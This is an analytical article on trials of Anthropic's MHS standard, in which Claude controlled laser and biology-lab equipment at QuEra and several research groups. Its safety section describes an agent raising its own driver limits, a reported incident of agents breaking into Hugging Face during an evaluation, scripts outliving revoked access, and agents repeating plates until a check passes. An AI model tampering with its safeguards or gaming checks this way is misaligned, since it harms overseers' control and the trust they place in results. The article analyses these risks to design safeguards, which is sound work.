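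The lock breaks when a disturbance shifts the laser's frequency further than the fine controls can correct. The laser may then settle in the wrong mode. Its modes are the frequencies at which a whole number of wavelengths fits into one round trip between its mirrors. If the round trip is 1.5 metres long, the modes are 200 megahertz apart, so a hop to the next mode puts the laser off target by 200,000 times the tolerance. Two filters inside the laser, a coarse birefringent filter and a finer one called an etalon, determine which mode it is most likely to settle in.

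Turning the coarse control back to its old setting after a mode hop doesn't restore the original mode, because the laser tends to stay in the new one. To recover it, someone has to sweep the coarse control past the point where the laser leaves the wrong mode, then quickly back off so that it settles in the right one. Because the laser can be steady and look locked even in the wrong mode, the last step is to check it against an absolute wavelength reference. The recovery took a QuEra specialist five to ten minutes, sometimes after a drive to the laboratory at night.

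### How Claude developed the recovery script

QuEra had automated recovery from common disturbances years earlier, and its Aquila computer, which customers use through Amazon's cloud service, runs with more than 99% uptime. The MHS trial dealt with rarer and more severe faults. A laser engineer, a software engineer, an algorithms specialist and a tester had already written a script for these faults that copied the steps a person takes at the bench. The script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze's summary of a longer account that QuEra wrote for Anthropic's announcement. If the script were rerun after each failure, with the same chance of success each time, it would need about 1.7 attempts on average, or more than four minutes, which is only slightly faster than a quick specialist.

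QuEra gave Claude control of a dedicated testbed worth about $700,000, within safety limits set by people. It divided the work into four roles, each given to a fresh instance of Claude. One instance proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, and another wrote the idea into the script. A third ran the script on the real laser and logged every step, and the last read the log and decided what to change. Because this reviewer doesn't share the others' working history, it may more easily notice that a promising idea has failed.

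The cycle ran hundreds of times, including overnight. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded 96% of the time. Claude's main change was to replace the fixed sequence with a decision tree. The new script reads the instruments first and chooses its steps based on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls. This saves time and probably improves reliability, since moving a coarse filter unnecessarily could knock the laser into another mode.

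Claude still needed people. It often asked for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night because nobody was there to answer. The team preferred too much caution to too little. Claude also couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware, because it understood the equipment only through code. If a mirror mount came loose, for example, Claude would see that the laser no longer responded as expected but might not guess why.

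### The 700 trials

For the formal test, QuEra induced seven types of fault in a randomised set of trials. The finished script ran without Claude and had no information about what had gone wrong.

| Method | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, by hand | — | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Hand-written script | 58% | about 150 seconds |
| Claude's script during development | 96% | about 6 seconds |
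| Claude's script in the formal test | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the simplest faults, 10 to 14 for the hardest |

If the 700 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 98.3% to 99.7%. noze doesn't say how many times the old script was run, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the 58% came from only 50 trials, the upper end of its interval would be about 71%.

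The interval for the new script is probably too narrow, though, because every trial used the same laser in the same room. A problem with the equipment could affect many trials in a row, and in its press release, QuEra (2026) traced all five misses to a single condition of the rig. Suppose QuEra ran the trials in 14 sessions of 50, and results within a session had a correlation of 0.1. The 700 trials would then carry about as much information as 700 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or 119, independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 96% and 99.9%. A second laser might also behave differently in ways that more trials on the first could not reveal.

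QuEra distinguishes the rig's condition from the software, which helps its engineers know what to fix. The distinction matters less to a customer, because a computer on the customer's site can develop a similar problem, and someone will have to deal with it whether or not the software caused it.

In 700 trials, the script never reported success when it had failed, which suggests a true rate of false reports below about 0.4%, again assuming independence. Accurate reporting is arguably more valuable than the success rate, since an operator can respond to a reported failure, whereas a laser in the wrong mode could spoil hours of work before anyone noticed. But if the script's wavelength reference drifted, the script would confirm the wrong frequency.

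Claude had developed the script on the same seven kinds of fault that QuEra used in the test, so the 99.3% is weak evidence of how the script would handle other kinds. Unplanned faults provide better evidence. The testbed was in a working laboratory where people walked past, and the laser hopped to the wrong mode 43 times without any deliberate disturbance. It recovered every time without human help, though a true success rate as low as 92% could still produce 43 recoveries in a row. The press release also credits these recoveries to the AI agent, so Claude may have taken part in some of them.

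noze describes the script as running in production, but Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, reported that it had run on the testbed and that live quantum processors were the next aim. QuEra's own post agrees. Anthropic's announcement is also misleading on this point, because it places the trial on the laser system "inside its quantum machines".

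On a machine that runs short jobs, a faster recovery mostly means a shorter wait. QuEra plans a computer called Libra, due in 2028, that would run programs for hours or days. A laser fault in the middle of such a program could corrupt the result beyond repair. Even a six-second recovery would probably come too late, because six seconds is extremely long compared with a quantum operation, so Libra will need a laser that rarely loses its lock.

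### Tuning the lock

QuEra next asked Claude to improve the lock itself. The feedback electronics use PID control, which combines corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and how quickly the error is changing. If the corrections are too weak, noise gets through, and if they are too strong, the loop overshoots and starts to oscillate. QuEra's laser had 12 settings for these corrections, and changing one altered the best values of the others. Trying every combination of ten values per setting would take a trillion tests.

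According to noze, Claude ran 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours. QuEra counts roughly 12,500 evaluations of the settings, so each experiment presumably covered many of them. The set-up detected and reversed every setting that broke the lock, and none made the laser hop to another mode.

The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour when unattended, but with the new settings it held throughout a test of roughly 19 hours. At the old rate it would have dropped about 30 times, so luck can't explain the difference. The test was too short to show that drops had become very rare, because a lock that drops once every six hours on average could still hold for 19 hours.

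Claude judged its settings by signals from within the feedback loop, which can make a laser look better than it is. The loop adjusts the laser to keep its own error signal small, so if the reference is unsteady, the laser follows it and the signal stays small. For example, the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports that the laser built by Yan and colleagues once seemed to be running correctly, but strontium atoms revealed an unexpected spike in its noise. Somebody had accidentally turned off a device that protected the reference cavity from vibration.

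QuEra therefore compared Claude's settings with a specialist's on a phase noise analyser outside the loop. The specialist retuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's result. The two locks were equally quiet across most of the measured range, but near 220 kilohertz the specialist's settings made the laser noisier than it would have been with no lock. Claude's settings reduced the noise there about a thousandfold. A measure similar to linewidth, the spread of frequencies in the light, improved from 58 to 21 kilohertz.

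Such a flaw is a known side effect of feedback. Li, Huie and colleagues (2022) explain that stabilisation loops push noise to frequencies outside their bandwidth and create "servo bumps". This happens because corrections arrive late. Noise at 220 kilohertz completes a cycle every 4.5 microseconds, so a correction that arrives 2.3 microseconds late pushes in the wrong direction. This probably happened with the specialist's settings, although QuEra describes the flaw only as a hidden resonance.

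The specialist missed the resonance because the instruments people normally watch while tuning don't show it, whereas the automated procedure scored the whole spectrum every time. Part of Claude's advantage therefore came from better measurements, and a specialist with the full spectrum on a screen might have removed the resonance too. The comparison covers only one manual tune, and QuEra's statement that Claude held the laser "steadier than a specialist's manual tune" depends on this one flaw. The analyser measured the light, not its effect on atoms, so error rates on a working quantum computer would be a more direct test.

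QuEra then had Claude tune the laser at a second wavelength, which its quantum operations use. After one unattended night, the lock was roughly ten times quieter than before and passed every acceptance test. QuEra says this job normally takes weeks. But the night's work would have been much harder without the calibrations, safety limits and maps of the important settings that Claude had from the first campaign, which had itself taken weeks to set up.

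Claude still takes part whenever QuEra tunes a lock this way, and the company plans to turn the procedure into a standalone tool. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* states that Claude did not stay in control of the laser after development, which is correct for the recovery script but not for tuning.

### Where the accounts differ

QuEra published its press release and its own post on the day of Anthropic's announcement. They conflict in places with the account QuEra wrote for Anthropic.

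| | QuEra's press release and post | QuEra's account for Anthropic, as noze summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the old script | Two to three weeks | Several months |
| Noise reduction at the first wavelength | Fivefold | About tenfold, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts |

The longer time may include interruptions while the shorter one counts only working time, but QuEra hasn't explained the difference. The difference greatly affects the comparison with Claude, because four people do 12 person-weeks of work in three weeks and about 52 in three months. QuEra also says that the Claude trial took weeks to get running. If the old script took only two or three weeks, Claude may have saved little time on the first laser, and the main benefit was a much better script.

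The two noise figures probably measure different things. The figure in millivolts is the size of the error signal that Claude was trying to reduce, and the fivefold figure is for frequency noise. Their starting points may also differ. Converting between amplitude and power can't reconcile them, because a tenfold drop in amplitude is a hundredfold drop in power. The independent measurement is more useful than either figure for comparing Claude with a specialist. It shows about a 2.8-fold improvement in the linewidth measure, nearly all of it apparently due to the flaw at 220 kilohertz.

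QuEra's own publicity is also somewhat inconsistent. The press release states that engineers "reviewed every step", yet Claude ran experiments overnight with nobody in the building. Except when Claude stopped to ask about an action, the engineers must have reviewed the logs and results afterwards rather than checking each experiment before it ran.

### How much of the gain came from MHS?

QuEra did not report a comparison run without MHS. The hand-written script could already operate the laser, so Claude might have been able to use the same interface. The enforced limits may have been the most important part of MHS here, since QuEra might not have left expensive equipment running overnight without them. Ordinary control software can also enforce limits, but someone would have had to build them in.

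The model's contribution is easiest to see in the recovery script, where it replaced a fixed sequence with a decision tree. That required redesigning the program, which takes more than finding better numbers for an existing one. The model also tuned 12 settings, but engineers often use conventional optimisation algorithms for that kind of search, and one of these might have found equally good settings if it had scored the whole spectrum and run for the same 16 hours.

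QuEra calls the testbed the trial's "single biggest enabler". This is plausible, because Claude could break the lock hundreds of times without interrupting a customer's work, and the wavelength reference clearly showed whether each attempt had worked. Few laboratories have $0.7 million of spare equipment. QuEra also had experience with AI agents, and by July 2026 its rules for using them on its control software already covered testing, review and when an agent should stop and ask.

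A fair comparison would need a run without MHS, a run with a conventional optimiser on the tuning task, and a script that the four specialists had improved over several nights of automated testing. If Claude did about as well without MHS, the 99.3% would be due to the model and the testbed rather than MHS.

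## The trials in biology laboratories

QuEra could check each laser recovery against a wavelength reference within seconds. Biologists rarely have a check that quick and reliable, because a liquid can look right and still contain the wrong amount of protein or DNA. Four groups tried MHS on biology work before the preview opened: Genentech, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and Tetsuwan Scientific. Anthropic published their accounts with its announcement. All four got instruments working together, but it is harder to tell how much MHS contributed.

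### Pipetting speeds at Genentech

Genentech chose the BCA assay, which measures protein using a reagent that turns purple. Protein changes copper ions in the reagent from Cu²⁺ to Cu⁺, and each Cu⁺ ion binds two molecules of bicinchoninic acid to form the purple compound, as Opentrons explains. *Protein assay workflow* (Prada, 2022) gives the typical range as 20 to 2,000 micrograms of protein per millilitre. The colour depends on how much protein gets into the well, so if a robot dispenses 5% too little of a sample, the measured concentration will be about 5% too low.

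According to noze, the researchers asked Claude to find the best pipetting speeds for two liquids, water and a solution of bovine serum albumin, the reference protein. Robotic pipettes, like manual ones, often work by air displacement, according to Wierenga's thesis on liquid-handling robots. A piston draws air upwards, and the liquid follows it into the tip. A thick liquid follows slowly, so if the piston moves fast and the tip leaves the well too soon, the tip contains less liquid than it should and may have drawn in some air.

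Claude compared the robot's transfers with one that an expert had made on the same plate. It settled on speeds of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, so drawing up 100 microlitres takes 0.7 seconds for water and 10 seconds for the protein. Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable for their equipment.

The remaining root-mean-square error, measured against the expert's transfer, was 0.016 for water and 0.181 for the protein solution. This measure gives large differences extra weight, so a few bad wells count heavily. noze gives no units. If the figures are differences in absorbance, the error for protein is large. On a standard curve where 1 milligram per millilitre gives an absorbance of 0.8, it would be about 0.23 milligrams per millilitre.

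The expert's transfer is also an imperfect baseline. The Scientist's *Improving Reproducibility with Automated Liquid Handling* lists uneven rhythm and varying speed as common errors in manual pipetting. If the expert pipetted by hand and drew up slightly too much, Claude would have tuned the robot to make the same mistake. Weighing the dispensed liquid would be a better check, because a microlitre of water weighs almost exactly a milligram.

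Opentrons had already automated the assay on its own robot, so the new part of Genentech's trial was that an agent coordinated the machines and adjusted the settings. Anthropic calls the trial a proof of concept. The published figures describe the pipetting speeds but don't show how accurately the finished assay measured protein.

### Why Claude made more foam

Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or to detect liquid, but it handled bubbles badly. Protein solutions tend to foam when a pipette mixes them. Bubbles in the tip displace liquid, foam can cause errors in the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and bubbles left in the well distort the final optical reading.

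When a bubble caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid again and produced more foam. The researchers had to explain that the error had a physical cause and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

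Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, which limits its physical reasoning. Claude may not understand how protein solutions behave, or it may understand foam but have failed to connect it with an error code. The second seems more likely, because a model trained on a large amount of laboratory writing can almost certainly explain why protein foams if someone asks. A person standing at the bench would have seen the foam, but *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that trying again with new settings is often the right response to an error.

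A case at Tetsuwan gives this explanation some support. After a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagents, the system looked for other connected devices and proposed spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge, a sensible remedy because spinning drives bubbles out of a liquid. The camera had already identified the problem, so the system only had to choose a response. But this was a single incident, and Tetsuwan was using its own software platform, which may have helped.

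Genentech could test the explanation by repeating its task with a camera above the plate. If Claude recognised the foam and changed wells, laboratories could avoid many such errors by adding cheap sensors. If Claude saw the foam and still retried in the same well, laboratories would need a better model or a person nearby. The saved instructions aren't evidence either way, because they cover a problem that people have already diagnosed. A partly blocked tip might cause a similar error and need a different remedy.

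The Next Web reported, citing Anthropic, that a Genentech scientist sent Claude a PDF of an experiment and Claude carried it out autonomously on equipment that used MHS. But Buntz writes that human experts had to intervene in the BCA assay. Both accounts could be true if the PDF described another experiment, or if Claude ran it after the researchers had saved their advice on foam. Either way, the account of the PDF experiment leaves out how much work people had done beforehand.

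### A dilution curve at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon team automated a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. Pharmacologists use the resulting curve to find, for example, the dose that produces half of a drug's maximum effect. They often prepare the doses by serial dilution. A robot might put the strongest solution in the first well, move half of it into a second well that contains an equal volume of water, mix, and repeat. If the first solution is 200 micrograms per millilitre, the next ones are 100, 50, 25 and so on.

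The team had written MHS drivers for a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm with awkward interfaces, spread over three computers. After checking that the system would not start under six deliberately created faults, they let an agent run the dilution with a coloured dye in place of a drug, because the dye was safe and made the result easy to see. The dye has no biological effect, so the "response" was the strength of its colour.

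The first plate had a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the readings from its most concentrated wells saturated. Absorbance is logarithmic, so a tenth of the light gets through the liquid at an absorbance of 1 and only a thousandth at 3. Beyond some point, so little light reaches the detector that the reading stops rising even if the dye is more concentrated.

The agent judged the curve by R², which measures how closely a fitted curve follows the data:

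R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the fitted curve) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect fit scores 1. The following invented readings show how saturation lowers the score, for a reader that cannot measure an absorbance above 3:

| Dye (µg/mL) | True absorbance | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
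| 12.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 6.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The best straight line through these six readings has an R² of about 0.80, because the readings rise steadily and then flatten at the top. Without the 200 reading, the other five lie on a straight line and R² rises to 1.

On the real plate, R² was below 0.9. Without human intervention, the agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration to 100 and ran a fresh plate, which gave a good fit. The team had designed the workflow to let the agent evaluate the curve and change the concentration range.

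The agent's decision was correct for a dye, but the same rule could be wrong for a drug. A drug's effect often levels off because it has reached its maximum, and researchers usually want to know where that happens. An agent that treated every plateau as saturation would remove the part of the curve that shows the maximum.

A good fit can also hide a pipetting error. Suppose the robot moves 45 microlitres at each step instead of 50, into wells that already hold 50. Each solution is 47% as strong as the one before instead of 50%, and the error compounds. After seven transfers, the last well is nearly a third weaker than intended. A straight line fitted to the dye readings would still have an R² above 0.99, because the strongest wells dominate the calculation. The team would need to check the volumes separately to catch the error.

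### How much time the standard saved

The Carnegie Mellon equipment has awkward interfaces. According to noze, writing its drivers and the software that coordinates them took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor set-up. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* includes completing the dilution curve in the same eight hours.

The several weeks probably include more than programming, though. A vendor also has to schedule the job, test the result and train the customer's staff, and will usually repair the system later. Communication also adds to the delay. A scientist and an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which built the AutoLabs system, can spend weeks working out the steps of one robotic experiment (PNNL, 2026). An agent that writes the code while the scientist watches removes much of that delay, whether or not it uses a standard.

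Anthropic also says that the Carnegie Mellon experiments now run about three times faster than before, but does not give either time. If an experiment took three hours before and takes one now, four experiments would save the eight hours spent on set-up, and a laboratory that needed only one curve would finish sooner by making it by hand.

Zihao Song, a doctoral student in the Baker and Pinglay labs at the University of Washington, works on protein design. A computer can produce a candidate protein for about one cent, but testing it at the bench costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. The work includes changing plates at four in the morning. Song had tried to automate it before, but gave up after weeks. With MHS, Song connected six instruments in under a week, including the time to write their drivers.

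Song's experience is the closest the biology trials come to a before-and-after comparison, because the same person attempted similar work in the same laboratory. But Song had learned from the failed attempts, and an AI agent can write drivers much faster than a student working alone, so Song might have done nearly as well with the same agent and no standard.

### Stopping a DNA reaction

One of Song's projects monitors qPCR, a reaction that copies a chosen stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. A fluorescent dye glows more brightly as the DNA accumulates, so the instrument can plot an amplification curve while the reaction runs. In ideal conditions the number of copies doubles with every cycle:

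copies after n cycles = starting copies × 2ⁿ

A thousand copies become about a billion after 20 cycles. Growth later slows as the ingredients run out. A researcher who wants to use the copied DNA, such as for sequencing, may prefer to stop before then, because too many cycles can produce unwanted by-products and distort the proportions of different DNA molecules.

Anthropic's summary describes an agent that watches the curves and "halts the procedure at the right moment". *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes a smaller role, in which the agent recognises the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent ends the reaction and cools the sample to 4 degrees. The researcher doesn't have to watch the screen but still has to be available. If a cycle takes one minute and the reply takes three, the DNA may have multiplied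 eightfold by then.

A conventional program could stop the reaction when the glow reached a set level. An agent would be more useful when the curve had an unexpected shape, such as a rise caused by a contaminated sample. The published figures do not include how often the agent recognised the right moment to stop, so its advantage over a simple threshold is unknown.

Song also had a robotic arm pass plates to a liquid handler. The arm runs on LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. Anthropic calls these handoffs collision-free but doesn't say how many there were. Even 20 handoffs in a row without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of about one in seven.

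### Evaporation that looked like a pipetting error

Tetsuwan's ResearchOS software needs a model of how precisely a robot dispenses different volumes so that it can choose good pipetting steps. Tetsuwan used MHS to improve this model through automated measurements. The robot made 9,143 dispenses, covering 300 types of transfer and 1,508 conditions, or about six per condition. According to noze, the tests used four liquids.

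The company found that roughly a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. Wells near the edge lose water faster than those in the middle. If the robot always fills the edge wells first, this water loss after dispensing can be mistaken for a difference between the robot's early and late dispenses. If "variation" here means variance, the square of the spread, removing a third of it would reduce a measured spread of 3% to about 2.4%.

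Tetsuwan already knew about edge evaporation, but its size was a surprise. The company made several corrections:

- It subtracted the background reading.
- It filled the wells to a constant volume beforehand.
- It excluded bubbles.
- It randomised the order of the dispenses, so that a well's position no longer matched its place in the sequence.

Tetsuwan says that most of the effort went into designing the measurements rather than the model. MHS made it practical to collect thousands of readings, but without these corrections, the additional readings would only have given a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

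The improved model predicted the precision of repeated dispensing about 12% better than the manufacturer's datasheet. Tetsuwan tested the model on 45 sessions that were not used to develop it. The model beat the datasheet in 31 of them according to Anthropic, and in 33 according to Tetsuwan's own post.

A sign test measures how surprising such a count would be if the two predictions were equally good. Each session would then be like a coin toss, and we would expect 22 or 23 wins. The probability of at least k wins is the number of sequences of 45 tosses with k or more heads, divided by 2⁴⁵. A two-sided test doubles this probability to allow for an equally lopsided result in the datasheet's favour.

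| Wins out of 45 | Published p-value | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (Anthropic's version) | about 0.001 | 0.0080 | 0.0161 |
| 33 (Tetsuwan's post) | about 0.003 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |

Tetsuwan's figures are consistent if it used a two-sided test. Anthropic's figures are inconsistent because 31 wins cannot give a p-value near 0.001. A one-sided test on 33 wins would give a p-value close to that, so Anthropic may have combined a p-value from one version of the analysis with a count from another. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either count, provided the sessions were independent. They may not have been, since sessions in the same laboratory can share a robot, a batch of liquid or humid conditions. If the 45 sessions carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, a 70% win rate would give a two-sided p-value of 0.12, which is weak evidence.

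The datasheet was also easy to outperform, because a manufacturer writes it for every customer and many liquids, whereas Tetsuwan fitted its model to measurements from its own laboratory. A simple average of those measurements might have outperformed the datasheet too. Comparing the new model with the one it replaced would show more clearly what Tetsuwan gained from the 9,143 dispenses.

### People in the loop

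Tetsuwan also used MHS in a qPCR project to study pollution in San Pedro Creek in California. The bubbles appeared in the reagents during this project. Anthropic's announcement describes the agent finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. Tetsuwan's own report adds that the centrifuge stood away from the robot's deck, so before the spin the system sent a message over Slack, a workplace chat service, asking a person to carry the sample there. After the spin, it asked the person to carry it back.

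The agent did well to find the remedy, and asking for help was reasonable when no robot could make the trip. But this recovery would have failed in an empty building, which matters to a laboratory that wants to run experiments overnight.

| Trial | Task | Baseline | Result | What people did | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech | Find pipetting speeds for the BCA assay | An expert's transfer | 140 µL/s for water, 10 µL/s for protein | Explained the foam and how to avoid it | Genentech |
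| Carnegie Mellon | Make a dilution curve with a dye | Several weeks for a vendor's set-up | About eight hours to set up | Designed the workflow, then left the run alone | The university team |
| University of Washington | Connect six instruments and monitor qPCR | Song's abandoned attempts | Connected in under a week | Decided when to stop the reaction | Song |
| Tetsuwan, creek samples | Run qPCR and recover from bubbles | None | Found a suitable centrifuge | Carried the sample there and back | Tetsuwan |
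| Tetsuwan, pipetting | Predict how precisely a robot dispenses | The manufacturer's datasheet | About 12% better | Found the evaporation and redesigned the measurements | Tetsuwan |

Anthropic openly discusses the foam at Genentech in its announcement. But its descriptions of the qPCR monitor and the centrifuge both leave out the person involved, which makes the agent look more independent than it was.

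### Selection and missing controls

Anthropic chose the few laboratories and manufacturers that got early access to MHS, and published their results when it launched the product. Failed projects were unlikely to appear among those results, so the trials can't show how often MHS works or how much time it would save an average laboratory.

Selection is less of a problem for the claim that something is possible. Someone at Carnegie Mellon connected those instruments in about a day's work, even if many other groups failed. noze also finds the accounts unusually honest because they describe where the agent went wrong, which is a good reason to trust the details. But the failures reported from the biology trials all ended with a remedy, and a representative set of trials would probably include some failures without one.

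Repeated trials would help even without more laboratories. According to R&D World, the AutoLabs team ran each of 20 versions of its agent system ten times so it could tell a better design from a lucky run. The accounts of MHS mostly describe one successful set-up at each site. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls for a record of all trials, including excluded ones, with the types of failure and the amount of human help in each. Most partners could collect this during normal work, since their agents already produce logs.

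The trials also did not test the main economic argument for a standard, which is that laboratories can reuse each other's drivers. Carnegie Mellon and Song both wrote drivers for their own machines, so their speed shows how quickly people with an AI agent can produce new drivers. Carnegie Mellon plans to publish its drivers, so a second laboratory with the same liquid handler, plate reader and arm could test reuse by downloading them and timing how long it takes to get its first curve. If that took one hour instead of eight, much of the saving would be due to the standard, but if it took most of a day, the saving so far would be due more to the agent's programming than to MHS.

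## Safety limits, human approval and restricted access

QuEra let Claude run a $700,000 laser testbed overnight, which would have been reckless without protection against bad commands. In MHS, a driver can refuse a command that breaks the device's limits, a person can approve or refuse a step during a run, and Anthropic decides which laboratories and companies get the preview. These controls prevent different mistakes. For example, a limit on laser power can keep an agent from burning a specimen but can't stop it from throwing the specimen away.

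### Limits, interlocks and emergency stops

A limit restricts a value, such as the speed of a robotic arm. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition holds, so a centrifuge with a lid interlock won't spin while the lid is open. An emergency stop halts a machine that is already running. MBF Bioscience and Strands Agents both write that devices declare all of these in MHS and that agents operate within them "by default", but neither explains who can change the default.

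A limit enforced by the driver is more reliable than one written in the agent's instructions, such as "never set the laser above 20 milliwatts". The driver compares the requested number with 20 and applies the same check every time, however badly the model has reasoned. A capable model would nearly always obey the instruction, but it can misread a unit or lose track of an instruction in a long session. QuEra's tuning work involved roughly 12,500 evaluations of the laser's settings, and a model that followed such a rule 99.9% of the time would break it 12 or 13 times in a campaign of that size.

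Virginie Ruetten's microscope at Janelia uses such a limit. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, it prevents an agent from accidentally raising the laser power enough to bleach her sample, a zebrafish. The safe power depends on the specimen, so the laser's maker couldn't have chosen the limit, and someone who knows the specimen has to set it.

The enforcement is "independent of the model", as QuEra describes it, only if the agent can't change the driver. The driver is software, so if it is in a folder that a coding agent can write to, the agent might try to clear an error by raising the limit instead of lowering its request. Agents sometimes go beyond their assigned task, as in the July 2026 incident, cited by noze, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A laboratory can reduce the risk by running the driver on a separate computer or under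 an account that the agent can't use.

Anthropic hasn't explained how MHS protects its drivers from tampering. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) lists this among the details missing from the announcement, along with authentication, network isolation, audit logs and role-based permissions, which could, for instance, let a student's agent view a microscope's images but not move its stage. The omissions matter because an intruder who took over a driver could remove the limits that would still constrain a hijacked agent.

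noze argues that containment has to be in the driver, because isolating an agent's software does nothing about an arm that hits a lens. This is right about damage to equipment. For machines that can injure people, though, a laboratory also needs physical interlocks that keep working when the computer running the driver crashes.

### The ScanImage driver

MBF Bioscience has published the most detailed account of the safeguards in an MHS driver. Its ScanImage driver checks all the settings together before a scan, so an impossible combination fails before any light reaches the specimen.

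This check would achieve little if an agent could then change every setting during the scan, so MBF Bioscience has kept the list of adjustable settings "deliberately short". A short list is also much easier to test. A developer could try all 1,000 combinations of three settings with ten possible values each, but twenty such settings would have 10²⁰ combinations. The company hasn't said which settings are on the list.

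The emergency stop skips the queue of waiting commands. Otherwise, if 40 half-second commands were waiting, it would take effect only after 20 seconds. Stopping a laser-scanning microscope safely also requires blocking the beam, because if the mirrors stop while the beam is on, all its light hits one spot. Anthropic doesn't say exactly what the emergency stop switches off.

The MHS interface also will not work until someone has properly set up ScanImage for the particular microscope. The company gives no reason, but the requirement makes sense because a power setting of 10% might deliver 15 milliwatts to the specimen on one microscope and 60 on another. A percentage limit therefore protects the specimen only after someone has measured how much power it allows on that microscope.

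These are sensible choices, but the evidence for them is a description by the company building the driver. The company was still testing the driver at the time and reported no results.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon team did report a test, which noze calls the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the trials. Before the dilution experiment, the researchers deliberately created six faults:

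- a missing plate
- a plate turned the wrong way round
- a plate reader that was busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that did not respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved.

Every fault on the list was present before the run began, so the test covered only the checks at the start. It did not include faults that arise during a run, such as a plate slipping out of the gripper, and the accounts mention no attempt to exceed a speed or volume limit. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the MHS drivers or the team's own coordinating software blocked the faults, which another laboratory would need to know if it downloaded only the drivers.

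Six successes are also very few. Suppose the six faults were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, and the system blocks any given fault with probability p. The chance that it blocks all six is p⁶. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.61, so a system that misses nearly four faults in ten would still get a perfect score one time in twenty. Longer runs of successes rule out more:

| Faults tested, all blocked | True block rate that would still give this result one time in twenty |
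|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

However, the researchers chose the faults rather than sampling them at random, and people tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Removing the plate 299 times would show how reliably the system detects a missing plate, for example in poor light, but not whether it detects a fault that nobody had considered, such as a plate with its lid still on. A laboratory would want to know both how reliable each check is and what share of real faults the checks cover.

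Carnegie Mellon's system blocked all six faults and ran the dilution experiment, but the accounts don't include how often it refused to run when nothing was wrong. That rate matters because a system that never started would also block all six faults. False alarms affect safety too, since people are likely to disable a check that keeps interrupting them.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* proposes four further kinds of test, with separate results for each:

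| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Rejected commands | An agent asks a stage with a maximum of 42 degrees for 45. |
| Conflicting actions | Two programs try to move the same arm. |
| Stale information | A camera has frozen, and its last image shows an empty space where someone has since put a plate. |
| Revoked access | A supervisor withdraws an agent's permission at midnight, but a script that the agent started at eleven is still running. |

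The last case is especially relevant to MHS because Anthropic recommends scripts for long tasks, and stopping the agent isn't enough if its script can keep running.

### Permitted commands and spoiled experiments

An agent can ruin an experiment without exceeding any device limit. It can waste the last 50 microlitres of a patient's sample while the liquid handler dispenses at a safe speed. It can also photograph treated and untreated cells at different microscope exposures, which makes the comparison worthless.

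Even a "read" command can damage a sample. Reading a stored temperature has no effect, but reading a new fluorescence image requires shining light on the sample, which gradually destroys the dye. If each image destroys 1% of the remaining dye, 100 images leave 37% of the original amount. An agent that kept checking the focus could use up most of the signal before the experiment began, even if the laser stayed below its limit. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* therefore recommends classifying commands by their physical effect instead of their software label.

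A driver could limit total exposure as well as power, for example by allowing each specimen a fixed dose of light. It would then have to track the dose and detect when someone had replaced the specimen. Anthropic hasn't said whether MHS supports such limits.

An agent can also spoil a study with permitted commands by repeating an experiment until it works. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent had a good reason to discard its first plate, because the readings had saturated. But suppose a faulty assay passes its quality check by luck 20% of the time. An agent allowed to try up to five plates has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a pass. Anyone who saw only the accepted plate would think the assay worked. A cap on repeats would reduce this risk, and keeping the results from discarded plates would let a reader detect the problem.

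The records have to come from the instruments as well as the agent. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a transcript of the agent's conversation is not evidence of what the machines physically did. If the agent reports that it dispensed 50 microlitres, the liquid handler's log is better evidence, and the measured weight of the dispensed liquid is better still.

### Approval and delegation

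Carnegie Mellon's agent decided by itself to repeat the dilution, whereas the University of Washington's agent asked the researcher whether to stop the DNA reaction. Both used MHS, so the difference came from how each laboratory had set up its agent.

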